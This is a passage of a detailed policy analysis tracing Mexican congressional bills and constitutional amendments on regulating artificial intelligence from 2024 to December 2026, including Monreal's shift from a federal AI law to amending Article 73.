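Two deputies from smaller parties proposed more limited measures in the same months. Ana Karina Rojo Pimentel of the Labour Party (PT), an ally of Morena, wanted to amend the general law on science so that Conahcyt, the federal science council, would write and update a National Strategy for the Appropriate and Ethical Use of AI. The deputies' gazette printed her bill, *Que reforma y adiciona diversas disposiciones de la Ley General*, on 14 February 2024. After consulting all levels of government, companies, academics and the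 public, the council would set out ethical criteria, methods for assessing risk and rules for audits. The strategy would guide federal, state and municipal policy, and the bill was referred to the Science Committee, according to Cámara de Diputados' *Impulsan reforma para crear la “Estrategia Nacional* (2024). The bill included no licences or fines for companies. A new science ministry replaced the council at the end of the year.

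Cámara de Diputados' *Piden facultar al Congreso de la Unión para expedir leyes* (2024), a bulletin from May, describes a proposal by Jesús Alberto Velázquez Flores, of the opposition PRD, to add AI to Article 73 of the Constitution so that Congress could pass a general law on the subject. He argued that clear rules would give developers legal certainty and reduce algorithmic discrimination, job losses and misuse of data. The bill went to the Committee on Constitutional Points. The PRD lost its registration as a national party after the June elections, so it could not press for a report.

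### How the 65th Legislature ended

Ricaurte and colleagues counted 43 initiatives on AI that legislators had presented in the two chambers by August 2024. García Giorgana and colleagues counted more than 35 and noted that most dealt with side issues, such as crimes, rather than the technology itself. Boutique Asuntos Públicos, citing the government's legislative database, found that none of the Legislature's notable AI bills had become law.

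| Sponsor and subject | Presented | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| Loyola (PAN), ethics council | May 2023 | In the deputies' Science Committee, no law |
| Madero (Grupo Plural), prohibited uses and fines | November 2023 | Within the Senate's April 2024 order to close old files |
| Rodríguez Carrillo (Movimiento Ciudadano), AI development agency | January 2024 | Pending in the deputies' Science Committee in May 2024 |
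| Rojo Pimentel (PT), national strategy | February 2024 | Referred to the deputies' Science Committee |
| Monreal (Morena), federal AI law | February or April 2024 | Within the Senate's April 2024 order |
| Velázquez Flores (PRD), Article 73 | By May 2024 | Referred to the deputies' Committee on Constitutional Points |
| Lagunes (Green Party), neurorights | July 2024 | Too late for the Senate's order, no law |

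García Giorgana and colleagues blame the presidential election for Congress's failure to discuss Monreal's bill. Time was certainly short, since the Senate's ordinary session ended on 30 April and the country voted on 2 June. On 25 April the Senate's board signed an order closing senators' initiatives that had no committee report. If Monreal filed on 2 April, that was 23 days later. The disputed filing date does not affect the outcome, because all three possible dates fall before the order's cut-off of 30 April. If the full Senate approved the order, it closed both Monreal's and Madero's bills.

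That order did not apply to Loyola's bill because it was in the other chamber. Javier López Casarín's Science Committee had been preparing a report on Loyola's bill in October 2023. On 20 March 2024, he presented his own bill for a federal cybersecurity law, which did not explicitly regulate AI. The Chamber's status list of 13 May, in Gaceta Parlamentaria (2024), still marked Rodríguez Carrillo's agency bill as pending before the Science Committee.

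### The end of the IFT

On 5 February 2024, about three weeks before Monreal's bill named the IFT as the AI regulator, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, of Monreal's own party, proposed abolishing the IFT and other autonomous bodies. By November Monreal was leading Morena's deputies and defending that reform. He argued that the IFT and the competition commission had served their purpose and were "exhausted", according to a press summary from the Cámara de Diputados (2024). He promised that their replacement would have technical independence, its own legal personality and its own assets.

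Congress approved the change, and the official journal published it on 20 December 2024, according to Access Now's *Principios de libertad de expresión y derechos humanos* (2025). In July 2025, a new telecommunications law transferred the IFT's regulatory work to a Telecommunications Regulatory Commission within the federal government's Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency.

Reviving the 2024 bill with the new commission in place of the IFT would produce a different law. Monreal's bill gave a body outside the president's control the power to decide which AI systems could operate in Mexico. With the new commission, that power would belong to the executive, whose ministries and police forces also use AI. *Expanding State Surveillance*, published by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil society groups, treats the loss of the autonomous regulator as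 a threat to independent oversight in telecommunications. That objection would apply at least as strongly to a regulator that could suspend a chatbot.

Congress faced a similar problem with the 2025 telecommunications law. An early draft would have let the new agency block digital platforms, but legislators removed the provision before passing the law, according to Pérez-Llorca's *Reconfiguration of the Telecommunications Sector* (2025). By then Monreal had turned to amending the Constitution. He proposed a change to Article 73 on 19 February 2025, and the Cámara de Diputados' *Análisis técnico preliminar* (2025) lists his proposal as sent to the same committee as Velázquez Flores's.

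## 2025 and after: changing the Constitution first

On 19 February 2025 Monreal, by then leader of Morena's deputies, proposed adding the words *inteligencia artificial* to section XVII of Article 73 of the Constitution, which already lets Congress legislate on information and communication technologies, broadcasting, telecommunications, the post and federal waters. His text, in the Cámara de Diputados' *Gaceta Parlamentaria* (2025), leaves any regulator, risk tiers or penalties for Congress to settle later in a General Law on the Use of Artificial Intelligence.

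The bill gives Congress 90 calendar days from the day the amendment takes effect to bring existing laws into line and 180 to pass the general law, but sets no consequence for missing either deadline. The order is odd, since Congress would have to adapt its other statutes three months before the AI law was due. If the official journal published the amendment on 1 March, the deadlines would fall on 31 May and 29 August, when neither chamber is in ordinary session.

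The Chamber of Deputies sent the bill to its Committee on Constitutional Points. A preliminary analysis by the Chamber suggested only drafting improvements. Monreal had marked the unchanged sections only up to XXXI, although the article runs to XXXII.

### Does Congress need an express power?

Monreal started from the principle of legality, under which a public authority may do only what the law empowers it to do. He then examined three sections of Article 73 and found each too narrow:

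- Section X covers commerce, so Congress could regulate only trade in AI.
- Section XVII covers information technology, but he considered AI broader than that.
- Section XXIX-F covers science, technology and innovation, but he read it as mainly about investment, technology transfer and the national science system.

He warned that a law passed on such a basis could end up in court. A third of the members of either chamber, among others, can ask the Supreme Court to annul a new law. People or companies it affects can also seek protection from it through a suit called an *amparo*.

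The opposing view is that Congress already has enough power to legislate on AI. Loyola relied on section XVII in 2023, and Monreal's own definitions support this view more than they support his. He described information technology as including software, and AI as a branch of computing that develops systems for tasks that normally need human intelligence. Those systems are software, so by his definitions they appear to be information technology. He took the definitions from a university's website and from Repsol, a Spanish oil company, which have little authority on the Mexican Constitution.

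He also left out Congress's power over personal data held by private parties, and section XXXII, which lets Congress pass any laws needed to exercise its other powers. With these included, Congress could probably use its existing powers to regulate most of the AI products that companies sell in Mexico, but not how state and municipal bodies use them.

Imelda Sanmiguel, a PAN senator, had a simpler argument for almost the same amendment. In *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto*, Sanmiguel Sánchez (2025) recalled a debate in the previous Legislature about whether AI was a federal matter, given the powers that Article 124 reserves to the states. She wanted to remove the doubt before Congress began to regulate. Her reasoning holds even if existing powers are sufficient, because a company facing a large fine would have a strong reason to challenge Congress's authority.

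The subjects in section XVII, such as telecommunications, generally belong to the federation alone, whereas section XXIX-F expressly provides for coordination between federal, state and municipal authorities. Monreal wanted a general law, but the two words he proposed do not require Congress to divide authority over artificial intelligence among the three levels of government. A court could conclude that the states had lost all power to regulate it, a problem neither sponsor addressed.

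### Monreal's silence about his 2024 bill

In his statement of reasons, Monreal wrote that Congress's existing powers did not allow for AI legislation. By that reasoning, the federal AI law he had proposed a year earlier would have been open to challenge. The statement never mentions that proposal, and Monreal did not explain why he had changed course.

His doubts seem to have arisen early. His footnotes give consultation dates of 5 to 7 August 2024 for the sources behind the constitutional argument, when he was still a senator and only four or five months after he proposed the federal law. So the move to the Chamber of Deputies did not prompt the rethink, though it may have given him a better chance to act on it.

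The text of the amendment supports two explanations for changing the Constitution first: he feared court challenges, and he now wanted a general law that could bind the states. The end of the IFT, the regulator his earlier bill relied on, may also have been a reason, but he did not mention it. He did not specify who would regulate AI, and named the science ministry and the federal digital agency only as bodies legislators should consult.

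### Sanmiguel's short amendment and Ávila's long one

Sanmiguel signed her bill on 11 February 2025, eight days before Monreal presented his, but she probably filed it after him, since its blurred receipt stamp appears to read 20 March. Her bill sets no deadline and does not require a general law. She wanted a broad legal framework that would let government agencies respond quickly with their own rules, because she thought AI could make any regulation obsolete within months.

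Eruviel Ávila, a Green Party deputy who chaired the Science Committee, wanted to put much more into the Constitution. He and 16 other deputies, from the Greens, Morena, the PT, Movimiento Ciudadano and the PRI, submitted a bill to the Permanent Commission on 6 August 2025. It appeared five days later in the Cámara de Diputados' *Gaceta Parlamentaria* (2025). Their statement of reasons also favours an express power for Congress, but most of it concerns rights and principles:

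- Articles 1 and 2 would guard against discriminatory bias in technology, with specific protection for indigenous and Afro-Mexican communities.
- Article 3 would bring emerging technologies into school curricula and require an ethical approach to AI that respects human rights.
- Article 4 would encourage AI in medicine and water management, and protect intellectual property.
- Article 6 would make AI part of the existing right to digital inclusion and define the term.
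- Article 21 would allow AI as a tool of public security, subject to ethical and human rights principles.

If the definition proved too wide, as Monreal's did in 2024, narrowing it would take another constitutional amendment. The policing clause would give police constitutional support for using AI before any statute had set limits, although academics had been asking for specific rules on police use since 2024.

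Ávila had consulted more widely than the other sponsors. In April 2025 his committee held a two-day congress with more than 55 experts, and in May it met diplomats, most of them from Arab countries, at an event that Monreal opened. One speaker at the congress, Claudia Marina Vicario Solórzano of the National Polytechnic Institute, contrasted the EU's restrictive law with the American preference for private innovation and Brazil's more social approach. She thought Mexico could take a middle position. Ávila's bill uses that phrase but leaves companies' duties to later laws.

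### Bills that did not wait

Other members of the governing coalition moved ahead without an amendment. On 24 April 2025 Mexico Business News reported that Morena and Green Party deputies had proposed a law to regulate AI, two months after Monreal, the Morena deputies' leader, had warned that such a law might not survive in court. The bill's stated aim was technological sovereignty, a term Monreal had also used in February to mean developing Mexican technology and relying less on foreign suppliers.

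Juanita Guerra, a Green Party senator, went further on 3 December 2025 by proposing a general law covering the public and private sectors, the *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Guerra Mena, 2025). She did not discuss in her statement of reasons whether Congress had the power to pass it. The bill defines "public administration" as the federal administration, and its opening articles give duties to federal bodies but not to state ones. That is a strange choice for a general law, although each state would have a representative on a new national council.

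The bill would put a National Artificial Intelligence Agency at the top. A National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Technology would assist it, and a technical committee would evaluate AI products, or the companies using them, every year. The bill describes the centre as both "deconcentrated" and fully autonomous, but in Mexican administrative law a deconcentrated body answers to a ministry, so the centre could not easily be both. The council would include the heads of the interior and foreign ministries, the consumer protection agency, the digital agency and the industrial property institute.

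Guerra's bill has two risk classes, compared with three in Monreal's 2024 bill. Neither class is for prohibited systems, though the bill lists prohibitions among its aims. High-risk systems fall into nine areas, including policing, health, education, employment, migration and elections. The list expressly includes software that filters job applicants, which Monreal's bill would probably, but not certainly, have treated as high-risk. It also includes systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime, some of which the EU bans.

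Parts of the high-risk list are far too broad. It includes search engines for legal documents and any AI that public servants use at work, so a clerk's translation tool would count as high-risk. The limited-risk class is narrower. Most of its entries, such as systems that do a preparatory task for an assessment, closely follow the EU Act's exceptions to its own high-risk class. A general-purpose chatbot does not clearly belong in either class.

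Under the bill's guiding principles, people could object to an AI system's decisions and, where appropriate, receive compensation. Humans would have to make final decisions, and systems would have to be explainable and produce reproducible results. Reproducibility would be difficult for most chatbots, which can answer the same question differently each time.

Its most unusual provision makes AI an "electronic person" with obligations but no rights, though another article contradicts this by applying the law to electronic subjects "with rights and obligations". AI itself would have to obey federal, state and municipal authorities and pay for the harm it causes. If a public hospital used software to read X-rays, as Guerra recommends for areas short of specialists, and the software missed a tumour, the patient would have a claim against a program that owns nothing. The rule would help the patient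 only if it made the developer or the hospital pay.

### The Senate committee's draft

With so many proposals in circulation, the two chambers opened talks on a unified AI law in September 2025, according to Mexico Business News. The Senate's special committee on AI, chaired by Rolando Zapata Bello of the PRI, handled the Senate's part of the work. In July, the committee had published its plan to amend the Constitution first and then pass a general law.

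The committee's 2026 draft went further than that outline by sorting offences into three grades, so that more serious breaches could carry heavier penalties. But Zapata Bello belonged to a small opposition party and could not pass a law without Morena's votes. Karina Ruiz introduced another AI bill in February 2026. By July, El Economista reported, the Senate had still not produced the general law it had announced, although narrower rules already covered the use of algorithms in the workplace.

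### 2026: a debate, a priority and a new amendment

In June 2026, President Sheinbaum called for a broad conversation about AI, digital platforms and the role of the state, according to El Imparcial's *Sheinbaum plantea discutir el uso de inteligencia artificial y regulación de plataformas* (2026). She did not endorse any of the pending bills. By late July she was preparing her own proposal on minors, according to El Economista.

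Morena's deputies took her words as a signal to start. Claudia Rivera Vivanco asked her group to begin work on a committee report for an AI bill she had presented a few weeks earlier, according to Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial*. Her bill emphasised privacy, transparency and measures against corruption. In July Monreal named AI as one of five priorities for the session opening in September, with others including femicide, indigenous peoples and insurance, according to El Imparcial's *Diputados alistan cinco reformas prioritarias para septiembre* (2026).

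Monreal's amendment had by then been with the Committee on Constitutional Points for 17 months. His deputy leader, Gabriela Jiménez, who had also signed Ávila's bill the year before, filed another amendment instead of pressing for a report on his. Her version changes the same section XVII, but would let Congress legislate on "the use and implementation" of AI systems, according to Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026). That wording is narrower than Monreal's, and a developer could argue that it does not cover training a model, which happens before anyone uses it.

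| Sponsor | Date | Change to the Constitution | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmiguel (PAN) | Signed 11 February 2025, probably filed 20 March | Adds AI to Article 73, section XVII | No deadline |
| Monreal (Morena) | 19 February 2025 | Adds AI to Article 73, section XVII | General law within 180 days |
| Ávila (Green Party) and 16 others | 6 August 2025 | Principles, rights and a definition across several articles | Later laws on each subject |
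| Jiménez (Morena) | August 2026 | Adds the use and implementation of AI systems to Article 73, section XVII | Congress consults state legislatures |

Jiménez's main new argument came from the Supreme Court. Reyes reports in *Morena Unveils Constitutional Reform to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that her bill cites the Court as observing that at least seven states had passed AI legislation since 2024 while a federal standard was still pending. The seven are the State of Mexico, Sinaloa, Querétaro, Michoacán, Oaxaca, Jalisco and San Luis Potosí. Jiménez warned that Mexico was heading for 32 parallel regimes.

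Her bill also cites the case Direct Amparo 6/2025. According to the bill, the Court found in that case that Mexican law left several intellectual property questions unresolved, including the use of protected works as training data and the ownership of inventions made with AI's help.

These observations show that there are gaps and that the states have started to fill them, but they do not settle the dispute over Congress's power. By Reyes's account, the Court did not strike down the seven states' laws or hold that Congress needed a constitutional amendment before it could act. The questions about training data arguably suggest that Congress can act without one, since it already legislates on copyright and could answer them by changing that law.

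Jiménez described her reform as an alliance with the state legislatures, not a replacement for them. She said that once it passed, Congress would invite their opinions and proposals for the AI law. This consultation would not by itself protect the laws that the seven states already have. The states would have more influence over the amendment itself, which a majority of their legislatures must approve.

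### Where things stood in December 2026

The September session opened without a quick vote on the constitutional reform, which was still pending on 14 September. La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reported that one party's deputies would support Sheinbaum's call for regulation once Congress had approved the reform. Ten days later, the president again asked experts and citizens to debate the effects of AI and spoke against banning it, according to Uribe's *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo* (2026).

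On 18 November, Congress reportedly still wanted a law by the end of the year. On 24 November, the Mexican Academy of Communication said that 12 of its members had reviewed an AI bill in the Senate and made 58 proposals, according to Quadratín's *Presentó AMDC 58 propuestas al Senado para fortalecer ley sobre IA* (2026). The academy had also joined discussions on the separate bill that Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez were preparing in the Chamber of Deputies.

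Sheinbaum's announcement on 3 December made a law in 2026 very unlikely. She postponed the forums on AI regulation until 2027 and acknowledged that people disagreed about whether humanity could lose control of AI, according to Zócalo's *Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026). El Imparcial's *Sheinbaum anuncia foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México durante 2027* (2026) lists specialists, legislators and representatives of various sectors as planned participants.

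The latest source, a newspaper column of 7 December titled *Inteligencia artificial* (López Martínez, 2026), treats the forums as an opportunity to build a legal response and proposes a national law with common guarantees and specialised supervision. By then, neither chamber had announced a committee report or a vote on a general AI law or on any of the amendments to Article 73. The deputies elected in 2024 have one more ordinary session, from February to April 2027, before their terms end in August.
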